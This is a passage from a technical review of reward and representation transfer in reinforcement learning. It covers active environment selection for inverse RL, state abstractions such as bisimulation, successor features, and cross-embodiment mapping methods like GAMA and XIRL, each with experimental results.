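gain(P) = largest eigenvalue of H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2)

In simple cases this means dividing the new information by the old. Suppose the delivery robot's learner has 9 units of information about the carpet penalty and 1 unit about the cost of a step. A floor that would add 3 units about carpets has a gain of 3/9 ≈ 0.33. A floor that would add 1 unit about steps has a gain of 1/1 = 1, so the learner chooses that floor for the next demonstration. The experiments use a variant that uses all the eigenvalues instead of only the largest.

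The matrices depend on the true reward, because the expert's behaviour depends on it, but the learner has only an estimate of that reward. The method therefore begins with a *warm-up*, in which the expert demonstrates in each available environment in turn. Once the estimate is good enough, the learner switches to the environment with the largest estimated gain.

After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the theorem bounds the loss in any environment P, seen or unseen. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

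d\* × d_U / (n × m) + g⊥(P) × B²

Here d_U is the number of independent directions in the reward weights that at least one training environment reveals, d\* is a similar number adjusted for noise in the demonstrations, and B is the maximum size of the weights. The term g⊥(P) measures how much the best behaviour in P depends on directions that no training environment reveals. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the left-hand part of the sum and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if every training floor has the same locked storeroom, the demonstrations never show whether the courier would want to go in. This matters on a new floor where the storeroom is open, and more demonstrations on the old floors won't help.

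The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up, but that length is a serious weakness. With the settings of the experiments below, the theorem's condition requires a warm-up of more than four million rounds. Villin and colleagues used 33 rounds and call the condition conservative. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover their experiments, though it does explain why the rule is sensible.

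### Random worlds with a known goal

For the main experiment, Villin and colleagues generated worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had ten training dynamics to choose from and received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps. It was then tested on 1,000 unseen dynamics, in which every action had a random result instead of the fixed one it had in training. Because the true reward was known and the policies could be calculated, the researchers could measure exactly how much worse each learned reward performed than the true one.

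The experiments used several types of training set. In a "uniformly diverse" set, rewards transfer about equally badly between any two of the ten environments. In an "arbitrarily diverse" set, some environments closely resemble each other and others are unlike the rest. The table gives the worst loss over the unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
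|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all ten dynamics | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Reward from GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
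| Copying across several environments (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Choosing environments by information gain cut the loss by about a third compared with cycling through them, but only in the arbitrarily diverse sets. In those sets, the learner concentrated on the most isolated environment and the five whose rewards transferred best to the rest of the set. In the uniformly diverse sets, its choices closely matched cycling but performed slightly worse. Almost all of the benefit there came from using several environments instead of one.

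Skipping the warm-up gave the best result in both columns, although the proof depends on it. In a separate test on the training dynamics, the loss rose steadily as the warm-up used more of the budget.

All these losses are small in absolute terms. A table entry of 12.63 is a loss of about 0.13 over 100 steps. If the rewards used the full scale the researchers allowed, an agent wandering at random would collect a reward of about 9 in that time.

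### When copying the expert does better

Contrary to the claim that rewards transfer better than policies, the table shows a lower loss for a policy that copied the expert's actions than for a reward learned in one environment. In the arbitrarily diverse case, the copied policy had a loss of 20.01 and the learned reward 24.36. In the uniformly diverse case, the losses were 15.05 and 18.18. The comparison is fair, since both methods had 100 demonstrations from a single environment, and the reward learner had the added advantage of replanning for each new one. In the arbitrarily diverse case, the copied policy's loss was also close to that of a reward learned by cycling through all ten environments.

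This is consistent with the theory of the feasible set. Replanning under new dynamics can produce bad decisions because part of the learned reward is unresolved. A copied policy depends on the old dynamics, but it avoids this source of error because it does not use a learned reward. Which error is larger depends on the case. In these random worlds, each action in each state has its own reward, so an action that gave a high immediate reward still does so after the dynamics change. That probably favours copying, though Villin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

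Other experiments also give mixed results. Kleine Buening and colleagues changed simulated robots' bodies and the gravity acting on them. They scored performance on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. For Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, copying the expert scored 130 in unseen environments and the best learned reward scored 69, apparently because the old way of swimming still worked. For the one-legged Hopper, copying scored −6 and environment design scored 52. For HalfCheetah, the scores were −14 and 35. In Fu and colleagues' maze, the new wall blocked the old route, so repeating the expert's actions could not succeed.

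A learned reward has the advantage when the old behaviour stops working, provided the demonstrations determined the reward well enough. Demonstrations from one environment often don't. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that extra demonstrations in a single maze brought no significant improvement, whereas 25 demonstrations spread over deliberately chosen mazes raised the score to about 65 per cent of the expert's. Choosing the environments deliberately didn't always help, since randomly chosen ones did about as well for Hopper and HalfCheetah.

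### Learning from mazes that nobody can solve

Villin and colleagues also tried their rule on sets of 100 seven-by-seven grid mazes. The expert earns a reward for waiting at any of three goals of different values. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. With a warm-up, it took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without one. Both versions beat environment design. These losses are for the 100 training mazes, so they show that the rule saves demonstrations but don't show whether the reward works in new mazes.

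In about a third of the mazes, walls cut the expert off from every goal, and the learner often chose these. Such mazes can still be informative, because the expert in these experiments prefers varied behaviour when nothing better is available. In an open maze with no reachable goal, it wanders evenly, which shows that none of the cells it can reach is worth more than another. A learner that had wrongly placed a reward on one of those cells can now remove it. In a solvable maze, the expert tends to walk to a goal and wait there, so most of the demonstration concerns a single cell. Kleine Buening and colleagues, however, write that unsolvable mazes "yield no information at all", and they consider it an advantage of their own rule that it generally picks solvable ones.

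The two papers conflict less than the quotation suggests. An unsolvable maze is useful when the expert has plenty of room to move, but if walls trap the expert in its starting corner, its behaviour reveals little about the rest of the maze.

This inference also depends on knowing how randomly the expert acts. Villin and colleagues simulate an expert whose randomness matches the learner's assumption exactly. They prove that a mismatch adds an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. With a human courier, the learner would not know the true level of randomness.

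The learned reward in these mazes is a list of 245 numbers, one for each of the five actions in each of the 49 cells. Every new maze uses the same list, which lets the researchers measure the error precisely. The list would not cover an eighth row of cells or a coarser map. Villin and colleagues suggest replacing it with features from the last hidden layer of a neural network, but they have not tested whether these features would keep their meaning in a new environment.

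## Gridworld tests of what compressed states keep

A state abstraction, or coarser map, is a function φ that assigns each original state to one of a smaller number of abstract states. It can leave an old reward function without a clear value, but it is useful because fewer states take less experience to learn. The agent learns and plans with the abstract states only, so whatever it learns in one cell applies to every cell that φ merges with it. However, it can no longer act differently in those cells or give them different rewards. This does no harm as long as the goal and the dynamics don't depend on the differences between those cells, but a change in either can make those differences matter.

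### One state or three columns

The standard example is a three-by-three grid. In Environment A, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand column. A *reward-maximizing* abstraction keeps enough information to act optimally. It can merge all nine cells into one state, because always moving right is optimal. A *reward-predictive* abstraction keeps enough information to predict the rewards from any sequence of actions, including suboptimal ones. For example, "right, down, right" gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1 from any cell in the left column. This abstraction can merge the cells within each column but must keep the columns separate, because moving right gives an immediate reward from the middle column but not from the left.

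In Environment B, the goal is the middle column. An agent with three abstract states can learn to move right from the left column and left from the right column. An agent with one abstract state has to behave the same way everywhere, so the best it can do is move left and right at random.

The grid example goes back to *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019). *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) added a second task with a different rewarded column and a barrier in a different place. The version with Environments A and B comes from *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021).

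### Bisimulation

The three columns are an example of a *bisimulation*, a grouping that merges two states s and t only if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. For every action a and every group G of merged states, it requires

expected reward(s, a) = expected reward(t, a)

P(next state is in G | s, a) = P(next state is in G | t, a)

The top and bottom cells of the left column pass this test. A left cell and a middle cell have the same best action, but they fail the test because moving right gives them different rewards.

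Another option is to merge states whose actions have the same Q-values (from the earlier formula) under the best policy. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) cites an older result that bisimulation gives a finer grouping than merging by Q-value. In Environment A, both methods happen to produce the three columns. On larger grids, merging by Q-value can combine two distant corners because their Q-values are similar, even though a new goal may require different actions in them.

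Predicting expected rewards also requires slightly fewer distinctions between states than bisimulation does. In an example from Lehnert and Littman, state A leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.5 on every step. State B leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 1 or a state that gives 0. The expected rewards after A and B are identical, so a reward-predictive representation may merge them, but a bisimulation would not. If a new goal rewarded only reaching the state after A, the agent would need to distinguish A from B, which the merged representation does not allow.

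### Trying every possible grouping

Lehnert and colleagues tested whether the advantage of reward-predictive abstractions holds beyond one convenient grid. They scored all 21,147 possible groupings of nine states on one task, separately by the reward an agent collected with each grouping and by the grouping's errors in predicting rewards over random ten-step walks. They then used the top 5 per cent on each score in other tasks.

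The researchers compared state groupings chosen for prediction with groupings chosen for reward on three sets of tasks: grids with columns, 100 random tasks that shared a hidden three-state structure, and small mazes with two goal positions and four wall layouts. In all three sets, agents earned more reward on average in the new tasks when they used the groupings chosen for prediction. The advantage shrank in the mazes when the researchers allowed only three abstract states, because a maze agent needs to know where it is and three states cannot record that. The candidates also included the trivial grouping that merges no states, which always permits the best policy but doesn't speed up learning.

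A second experiment used sequences of 20 tasks. Each task had nine states built from one of two hidden groupings, one used about 75 per cent of the time and the other about 25 per cent. Between tasks, the researchers reshuffled what the actions did and where the reward was. An agent that selected abstractions for prediction stored two of them and earned the best possible reward. An agent that selected them for reward had to store at least four or five to do as well, because a grouping that suited one task often failed on the next. Both agents had complete tables of each task's dynamics and rewards, so the experiment compares the abstractions themselves and gives little evidence of how easily an agent could learn them.

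In a third experiment, agents had to learn from experience. The tasks used two ten-by-ten mazes that were mirror images, so the best action differed in every cell. The researchers added an irrelevant variable, either a light that switched on and off or a colour that changed at random in half the maze. This doubled the number of states to 200, which the agent saw only as index numbers. The reward-predictive agent learned to ignore the light in the first task and the colour in the second. It reused both abstractions in the remaining three tasks, including in the mirrored mazes, and learned those tasks faster. The reward-maximizing agent reused an abstraction only in the third task, which was identical to the first.

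### Changed dynamics and a broken dial

Lehnert and Littman ran a simpler test of changed dynamics on a grid of 100 cells. They learned one abstraction by predicting rewards and another by predicting the Q-values of the best policy, each with 50 dimensions. They then froze both and trained agents on a second grid with different transitions and rewards. With enough data from the new grid, agents using the reward-predictive abstraction usually learned a policy that reached the goal within 22 steps, and they needed less data than an agent that learned the new grid from scratch. Agents using the value-based abstraction almost never did. Every run that didn't reach the goal within 22 steps also failed to reach it within the limit of 5,000 steps.

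A combination lock task showed the limits of the better method, reward-predictive abstraction. The lock has three dials with five positions each, which gives 125 states. In training, the right dial was broken and spun at random, and the reward depended on the other two. The abstraction therefore ignored the right dial, which left 25 states. In the first test, the researchers changed the winning combination and reversed the direction in which the left dial turned. The abstraction still sped up learning considerably. In the second test, the middle dial was broken instead, and the right dial was part of the combination. The agent now did worse with the abstraction than with none, because the abstraction ignored a dial that the agent had to set.

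A reward-predictive abstraction therefore still depends on the tasks it was learned from, though less than a reward-maximizing one does. The three columns, for example, would also be useless in an environment that rewarded the top row.

### Successor features

*Successor features* reuse more than a grouping of states. They store what a policy will encounter, so that an agent can quickly work out how good that policy is for a new goal. The method, as Abdolshah, Le and colleagues (2021) set it out in *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments*, starts from a reward that is a weighted sum of features, like the delivery robot's:

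R(s, a) = x(s, a) · w

Here x lists the feature values, w lists their weights, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. For a policy π, the successor features ψ are the expected discounted totals of each feature, starting with action a in state s:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of x(s₁, a₁) + γx(s₂, a₂) + γ²x(s₃, a₃) + …

The policy's value is then Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. If only the weights w change, the agent can estimate the new ones from a few observed rewards and recalculate every value without relearning ψ.

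The delivery robot's weights were 20 for a delivery, −1 for a step and −5 for carpet. Suppose the manager replaces the carpet with a mat that cleans the wheels, worth +3. Without discounting, the totals for three routes are:

| Route | Deliveries | Steps | Carpet or mat | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, then east along the north wall | 1 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Through the middle | 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
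| East, then north along the east wall | 1 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A robot that had stored these totals could switch to the middle route at once. But suppose the new goal is to avoid disturbing a meeting beside the north wall. The first and last routes have identical totals, so they get the same value whatever the weights are. No stored feature separates them, so the robot would have to gather new information. A robot's reward model can lack a feature in the same way.

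New dynamics cause a different failure. After the builders put up their partition, the north-wall route no longer leads to a delivery, but its stored total still includes one. The weights are correct, but ψ is out of date. In the mazes of Lehnert and colleagues, agents that reused old successor features did worse than agents that learned new ones from scratch. The researchers also taught agents two scales on a simulated guitar. An agent that reused a reward-predictive abstraction, which grouped fretboard positions that produce the same note, played the second scale correctly after ten episodes. An agent that reused successor features had not yet learned it by then.

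Abdolshah and colleagues treat the old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones and correct them with data from the new environment. They also prove a bound on the loss from using one environment's best policy in another. The bound grows with the differences between the environments' rewards and transition probabilities. The method assumes that both environments have the same states, actions and features, so it cannot add a missing feature when it updates the successor features ψ.

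An earlier design kept dynamics and reward in separate neural-network modules. In *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) jointly trained an encoder to compress the state and a model to predict the next compressed state. The reward module learned to choose actions based on the compressed states. For a new reward, they retrained only the reward module. For new dynamics, they retrained the prediction model and kept the encoder, assuming the old compression contained everything the new task required. They also trained the network to reconstruct the original state, which favours keeping details that the current reward doesn't use. Despite its name, the reward module stored a policy and value estimates, both of which generally depend on the dynamics.

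### Recent tests

Newer work has made some kinds of transfer more effective by restricting what may change. In *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025) compared successor features with *default features*, which also incorporate the rewards collected along the way. They tested both in a four-room environment with four possible goals, changing only the rewards at the goals. Default features let the agent directly calculate the best policy for each new set of goal rewards, though the calculation includes a penalty for departing from a default policy. Successor features guaranteed only a policy at least as good as those already stored. But default features stop working if any reward before the goal changes, while successor features can handle that change. For the delivery robot, default features would allow a new value for the delivery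 but not a new carpet penalty.

Mustakim and Lehnert kept the goal and the dynamics fixed and made the task longer. Their agent searches an infinite grid and observes only whether its last move took it closer to the goal ("warm") or further away ("cold"). The abstraction keeps only the last few moves and signals. They calculated a policy from starting points within three steps of the goal and tested it from 50 steps away. A memory of four steps worked best. With one or two steps, the agent often could not tell which way to go. With more than four, it increasingly met histories that had never occurred in training, and it then acted at random.

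Their theorem describes the same trade-off. It bounds the loss in the new task by the sum of two errors, one from merging states that differ and one from differences between the abstract versions of the old and new tasks. Adding abstract states reduces the first error but can increase the second. Both errors count most in the states that the agent visits often. This weighting permits much smaller abstractions than strict bisimulation does, but it also ties an abstraction to a policy. In a long corridor with a reward at the left end, an abstraction fitted to a policy that always walks right could merge the whole corridor into one state and leave the reward out of the agent's model.

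### Whether the old goal survives

In most of these experiments, the agent keeps its representation but receives new rewards in the new task. The results still help with the opposite case, in which an agent simplifies its model and has to keep its goal. A reward function carries over exactly if it gives the same reward to all the states that the new model merges. Bisimulation guarantees this for the goal and dynamics used to compute it, but merging states that share a best action does not, even for the agent's current goal. In Environment A, if the single merged state averages over all nine cells, moving right earns a reward of 1/3 everywhere, as Lehnert and colleagues point out. The agent still moves right, but its model no longer represents that the reward is for reaching the right-hand column.

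New dynamics can also make the grouping wrong. If a wall blocked only the top row, the top cell of the left column would no longer lead where the other two do. Reaching the right-hand column would still earn the reward, but a model with three states could not represent the wall.

The function φ is known in all these tests, so the researchers can check which old states each new state contains. De Blanc's agent, which replaces classical physics with quantum physics, starts without such a function. In robot control experiments, researchers try to learn a mapping between two state spaces from data.

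## Robot-control experiments that learn a mapping between two state spaces

Suppose the delivery robot has to learn its job by watching a human courier, or a simulated robot whose arm has an extra joint. The demonstrator's states consist of different variables from the robot's, and no one has specified which of their states correspond. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) treats this as a change in the robot's shape, sensors and dynamics that may leave the goal the same. The robot needs a mapping between the two sets of states before it can pursue that goal.

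### What the mapping has to preserve

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, define when a correspondence is good enough for control. Call a state and an action an *optimal pair* if some best policy takes that action in that state. A correspondence has two parts, a map φ from the learner's states to the expert's states and a map ψ from the learner's actions to the expert's actions. It must meet three conditions:

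- If φ(s) and ψ(a) are an optimal pair for the expert, then s and a are an optimal pair for the learner.
- Every state and action in the expert's optimal pairs has a counterpart in the learner's environment.
- Wherever the learner's s and a map to an optimal pair, the dynamics agree: φ(T_L(s, a)) = T_E(φ(s), ψ(a)).

Here T_L(s, a) is the learner's next state and T_E(s, a) is the expert's, both in deterministic environments. The equation means that acting and then translating leads to the same state as translating and then acting. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner with such a correspondence can act optimally by translating its state into the expert's, picking the expert's best action there, and translating that action back into one of its own.

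The conditions resemble bisimulation, but they link two environments and apply only along optimal behaviour. This allows φ to drop a lot of information. One example maps a pole on a moving cart to a pendulum on a fixed pivot. The map keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity and ignores the cart's position and speed, which are redundant for an agent that already swings the pole up and balances it optimally. However, no pendulum state could represent a later goal of parking the cart in the middle of its track.

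### A corridor with two correspondences

The conditions on optimal pairs refer to the goal. A small example shows why the dynamics alone would not be enough. A robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it runs into an end wall. A second robot is in an identical corridor, and we want to match each cell in one corridor with a cell in the other.

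Exactly two one-to-one maps preserve every move. One sends each cell to the cell with the same number and leaves the actions alone. The other, the mirror map, sends cell s to cell 6 − s and swaps left and right. For example, moving left from cell 2 leads to cell 1. Under the mirror map, this becomes moving right from cell 4, which leads to cell 5, the image of cell 1. The map also preserves moves at the walls, because the first robot stays in cell 1 when it pushes left and the second stays in cell 5 when it pushes right.

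Both maps would still fit perfectly if each robot recorded a million moves. But if the first robot's goal is to reach cell 1, the mirror map sends the second robot to cell 5, the wrong end. Methods need information beyond the dynamics to exclude the mirror map, and they differ in what information they use.

### Alignment from shared tasks

Kim and colleagues use tasks that both bodies have already demonstrated. Their method, generative adversarial MDP alignment (GAMA), takes its name from the Markov decision process, the standard formal model of states, actions and rewards. The demonstrations include actions but are *unpaired*, which means that nobody has marked which moment in one matches which moment in the other. They can start in different places, and some are twice as long as others. GAMA works as follows:

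1. For each shared task, one network learns to copy the expert's actions. Another learns to predict the learner's next state from its current state and action.
2. GAMA sets up a state map f, from the learner's states to the expert's, and an action map g, from the expert's actions to the learner's. With the copied expert policy in between, they form a complete policy for the learner.
3. Training adjusts f and g to meet two demands. The combined policy must reproduce the learner's own demonstrations, and the learner's steps, once translated, must look like real expert steps to a discriminator.
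4. For a new task, only the expert gives demonstrations. GAMA copies the expert's policy for that task and places it between the same f and g. The learner needs no reward and no practice.

In the corridor, a shared task can rule out the mirror map. If both robots have shown how to walk from cell 5 to cell 2, the mirror map turns one robot's walk into a walk from cell 1 to cell 4, which doesn't match the other's. Walking to the middle cell from both ends equally often wouldn't rule it out, because that task is the same when mirrored. More generally, Kim and colleagues note that each additional task tends to leave fewer possible maps, so a map that fits all the tasks is more likely to work for a new one.

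They measured the accuracy of the learned maps in simulations where they knew the correct map. For the cart and the pendulum, GAMA's average error was 0.178, compared with 1.62 for the best of the other methods. In a harder test, the learner was a two-link arm, and the expert's coordinates were rotated by 180 degrees. An arm that lies flat on a table moves in the same way whichever direction it points, so its dynamics would fit any rotation. The shared tasks, reaching for various targets, provided the information needed to determine the rotation. The new task was to trace letters, and the translated demonstrations were about as useful to the learner as demonstrations in its own body.

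### Alignment from random movements

Shared tasks are expensive, because somebody has to train or control both bodies until they perform well. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency*, mostly use unpaired recordings of random movements instead. They first train a forward model F, which predicts the next state in the environment where a policy already exists. They then freeze F and train a state map G and an action map H from the new environment to the old one. For a recorded step from x to x′ under action a, the main training signal is the error

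‖G(x′) − F(G(x), H(x, a))‖

This error measures how far the mapping is from satisfying Kim and colleagues' third condition, and training minimises it. Discriminators also test whether the translated states and actions look like real ones, and a further penalty applies if translating an action there and back changes it. Freezing F prevents G and F from both learning to output zero for everything, which would also make the error zero.

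The mirror map would also make this error zero, and visit frequencies can't rule it out, because a robot that moves at random visits both ends of the corridor equally often. Zhang and colleagues' method uses the actions as extra information. If the two environments differ only in how the agent senses its state, the researchers fix the action map so that each action corresponds to itself. "Left" then has to mean "left", so the mirror map fails at the first step. If the robots' bodies differ, the researchers start training with the shared joints matched and any extra joint copying its neighbour's commands. Training can move away from this starting point, so the initial matching favours the intended map but doesn't guarantee it. Someone must also know which joints correspond.

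In the main test with different bodies, the researchers trained a policy on the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, where it scored 6,270. They then used the learned maps to run it on a version with a third leg, without further training, and it scored 2,471. With maps trained without the dynamics error, it scored −43. The learned maps were therefore useful, though the policy lost about 60 per cent of its original score.

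Zhang and colleagues also linked camera images of a real robot arm to states in a simulator, using 11,000 recorded steps of random movement. The average error in the position of the arm's end was 0.025 on new random movements and 0.033 on smooth ones, compared with 0.18 and 0.21 without the dynamics. The experiment measured whether the map found the right state, but did not give the real arm a goal to pursue.

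### Adding a shared space and a sense of time

Videos of people at work don't record muscle forces, so a method that needs the expert's actions cannot learn from such videos. In *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations*, Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021) therefore use only states. They still rely on unpaired demonstrations of shared tasks. They train state maps in both directions so that a discriminator cannot distinguish translated steps from real ones, and so that a state mapped to the other body and back returns to its original value.

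They add two things to this. First, both maps pass through a *latent space*, a compressed description common to the two bodies. A discriminator predicts from a compressed step which body produced it, and training adjusts the compression to make this prediction as hard as possible. This tends to remove information about the body, while information about the task remains.

Second, the maps must preserve a state's position in time. A separate network for each body learns to give every state in a demonstration the number γ^k, where k is the number of steps left. With γ = 0.9, the final state gets 1 and a state ten steps earlier gets about 0.35. A state and its translation should get the same number. The researchers warn that without this requirement, a map could send the beginning of a task to its end and back again without breaking any of the other rules.

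In the corridor, for example, suppose the shared task is to walk from cell 1 to cell 5 and back. The robot takes every possible step once in each direction, so the mirror image of the walk contains the same set of steps. A discriminator that sees one step at a time cannot tell the walk from its mirror image. But the mirror map would match cell 1, where the walk ends, with cell 5, where the other robot is only halfway through.

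Once the maps are ready, the expert demonstrates a new task and the program translates the demonstrated states into the learner's state space. A model trained on the learner's random movements fills in the actions, and the learner copies the result. In the tests, the shared tasks were to reach various targets, and the new tasks were to reach four others placed as far away as possible. The table gives scores for two pairs of simulated bodies, where 1 is an expert's performance.

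| Method | Six-legged ant to four-legged ant | Four-legged ant to HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Without position in time | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Without hiding the body in the latent space | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| CycleGAN (discriminators and there-and-back translation only) | 0.22 | 0.80 |

The score of 0.43 has a standard deviation of 0.50 over ten runs. The results would look roughly like this if four runs succeeded completely and the other six scored zero, as one would expect if training sometimes settled on a wrong map. The simpler CycleGAN did better on the same pair, so the value of each component seems to depend on which other components the method includes.

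### Imitation without shared tasks

*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) does without the shared tasks and uses a single expert demonstration. The method looks for a way to match the expert's state-action pairs to the learner's so that pairs far apart for one are also far apart for the other. The learner earns more reward the better its behaviour fits such a matching.

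A mirror map leaves all distances unchanged, since cells 1 and 3 are as far apart as cells 5 and 3. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, when the two environments are distance-preserving copies of each other, the method finds an optimal policy only up to a transformation that preserves distances. For example, when a simulated two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah, it moved either forwards, as intended, or backwards, depending on the random seed used in training. The researchers suggest trying several seeds to find the optimal policy, but someone then has to pick out the right result, which requires knowing the goal in the new body.

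In *Learn what matters*, Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022) also use no shared tasks. They first reduce the expert's state to the variables that seem relevant. To find these, they mix real steps from the demonstrations with fake ones made by pairing states at random, then keep the variables with the highest *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing a variable helps to tell real steps from fake ones. For running robots, these were the position and height of the torso. The learner then trains its policy together with a map from its own states to these variables, and a discriminator compares the mapped steps with the expert's.

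In tests with three simulated bodies, the one-legged hopper and the walker travelled about half as far as they did when trained on their true rewards, and HalfCheetah travelled about 13 per cent as far. With three variables kept, the hopper and HalfCheetah lay on the floor and pushed themselves along. With more, they lifted their torsos and moved more like the expert.

Franzmeyer and colleagues call the problem "under-defined" and ask whether a humanoid that imitates a cheetah should crawl like the cheetah or walk in the same direction. They require their maps to treat a state the same way at every moment, which prevents many degenerate solutions. But a map that swaps forwards and backwards also meets this requirement, so the requirement alone would not exclude the corridor's mirror map.

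### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

None of these methods transfers the expert's reward function. Raychaudhuri and colleagues transfer demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues transfer policies, and GAMA can transfer either. The two methods without shared tasks do reward the learner, but for resembling the expert. Newer work on robots also often transfers skills rather than reward functions. In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026), a robot succeeded in 48.6 per cent of attempts at tasks it had seen only in videos of other bodies, and almost never succeeded without those videos.

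A state map could also transfer a reward. If f translates the learner's states into the expert's, the learner's reward for state s can be the expert's reward for f(s). The learner could then find its own way to the goal, which could matter if its body allows a better strategy than the expert's. But errors in the map would be more dangerous than when the learner copies the expert, because a learner that maximises a translated reward may seek out states where a faulty map makes the reward too high. Copying mostly keeps the learner close to states the expert visited, where there was data to learn the map.

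### A reward learned from videos of different bodies

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), short for cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning, transfers a reward without an explicit map between state spaces. It learns from videos of several different bodies completing the same task, with no action labels or paired frames.

A neural network called the encoder turns each frame into a list of 32 numbers, its *embedding*. To train the encoder, the program picks a frame from one video, such as frame 30, and finds the frames with the most similar embeddings in a second video. It then searches the first video for the frame whose embedding is most similar to theirs. If it arrives at frame 34, the penalty is (34 − 30)² = 16. To keep the penalty low, the encoder has to give similar embeddings to frames that show the same stage of the task, whichever body appears in them.

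The goal is the average embedding of the last frames of all the videos, and the reward is the negative squared distance to it:

r(s) = −‖e(s) − e_goal‖² / κ

Here e(s) is the embedding of the current frame and κ is a scaling factor. The reward rises towards zero as the current frame looks more like a finished task. The last frames also show which end of the corridor is the goal, provided every video shows a success. A failed attempt would add the wrong final frame to the average. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) addresses the case where some attempts fail.

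Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL in a flat simulated world where an agent pushes three blocks into a marked zone. The agent had one of four bodies, either a stick in one of three lengths or a round gripper with two arms. The long stick could sweep up all the blocks at once and needed about 48 time steps on average, while the gripper often moved one block at a time and needed about 111. The researchers trained the reward on videos of three bodies, then had an agent with the fourth body learn the task from that reward alone, and repeated this for each body. XIRL's reward worked clearly better than the other learned rewards. In some cases agents learned faster with it than with the true reward, which they received only at the end of an attempt.

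They also trained a reward on real videos of people pushing an object and used it to teach a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster than with an earlier method that required people to pair frames. No real robot learned a policy in these experiments. In a related drawer-opening task, the learned reward gave partial credit to an arm that moved towards the drawer and then collided with it. Such credit can help early in training, but it rewards the arm for looking closer to success, whether or not the drawer will open.

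Distance in an embedding can also reflect things that are not part of the goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a version of XIRL's reward that used the simulator's state variables instead of images, with demonstrations from only one other body. This reward measured distance in all the variables, including the agent's own position. When they kept only the variables with high mutual information, mainly the block positions, both bodies they tested scored close to the maximum and did better than with the full set. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) also adopts XIRL's distance-to-goal reward but produces the embedding differently.

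### Reward learning in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods define the reward by how objects move. A cup tipped over a bowl moves in much the same way whether a hand or a gripper holds it, so the program doesn't have to match the hand to the gripper. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes one such system, Human2Sim2Robot, which extracts an object's path from a single human demonstration and turns it into a reward for a robot in simulation.

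*GenFlowRL* (2025) tested an object-based reward on a real robot arm in four tasks, including pouring and folding. The researchers recorded five human demonstrations per task and played back preset robot movements that matched them. The reward rose steadily during these movements, which is encouraging, but the arm did not learn from the reward, and it might also rise during some incorrect movements.

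Other groups train a single reward model for many tasks and robots, which estimates a robot's progress from a written instruction and a video. *RoboReward* (2026) compares how well 22 models do this, using recorded attempts with progress labels from 1 to 5. The best, an eight-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose, was off by an average of 0.67 points in one set of results and 0.77 in another. Accuracy varied sharply between robot bodies, scenes and camera angles, and the model with the best average was not the best everywhere.

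*Robometer* (2026) adds a test of whether its reward model gives increasing scores to failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, including for robots, viewpoints and scenes that were absent from its training. *RoboValue* (2026) keeps the goals fixed and reports separate scores for new bodies and new environments, with no extra training for either. On a measure of how well a model tracks progress, ProcVLM-2B scored 53.7 for new bodies and 45.5 for new environments, while RoboFAC-7B scored 27.1 and 6.0. Both of these models performed worse with new environments than with new bodies.

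These benchmarks mostly test a reward model on recorded attempts, but a robot that learns from the model will produce new behaviour, including behaviour that the model wrongly scores as success. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) stresses this risk and calls for high precision, meaning that few of the attempts the model marks as successful are failures.

### Pairs that were chosen to match

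The researchers picked pairs of environments in which a good correspondence exists, or nearly exists. An arm with two links resembles an arm with three, and engineers build a robot's simulator to resemble the robot. Kim and colleagues prove their results only for pairs that meet their conditions, although GAMA also worked on some pairs that meet them only approximately. They note that a robot cannot find a meaningful correspondence or imitate the task if the task needs joints that a human has and the robot lacks.

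Training would still produce a map between two state spaces that have no good correspondence. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible map can make any two sets of data look alike, whatever structure they share. The experiments do not include such a pair, so they do not test whether a method can detect the mismatch.

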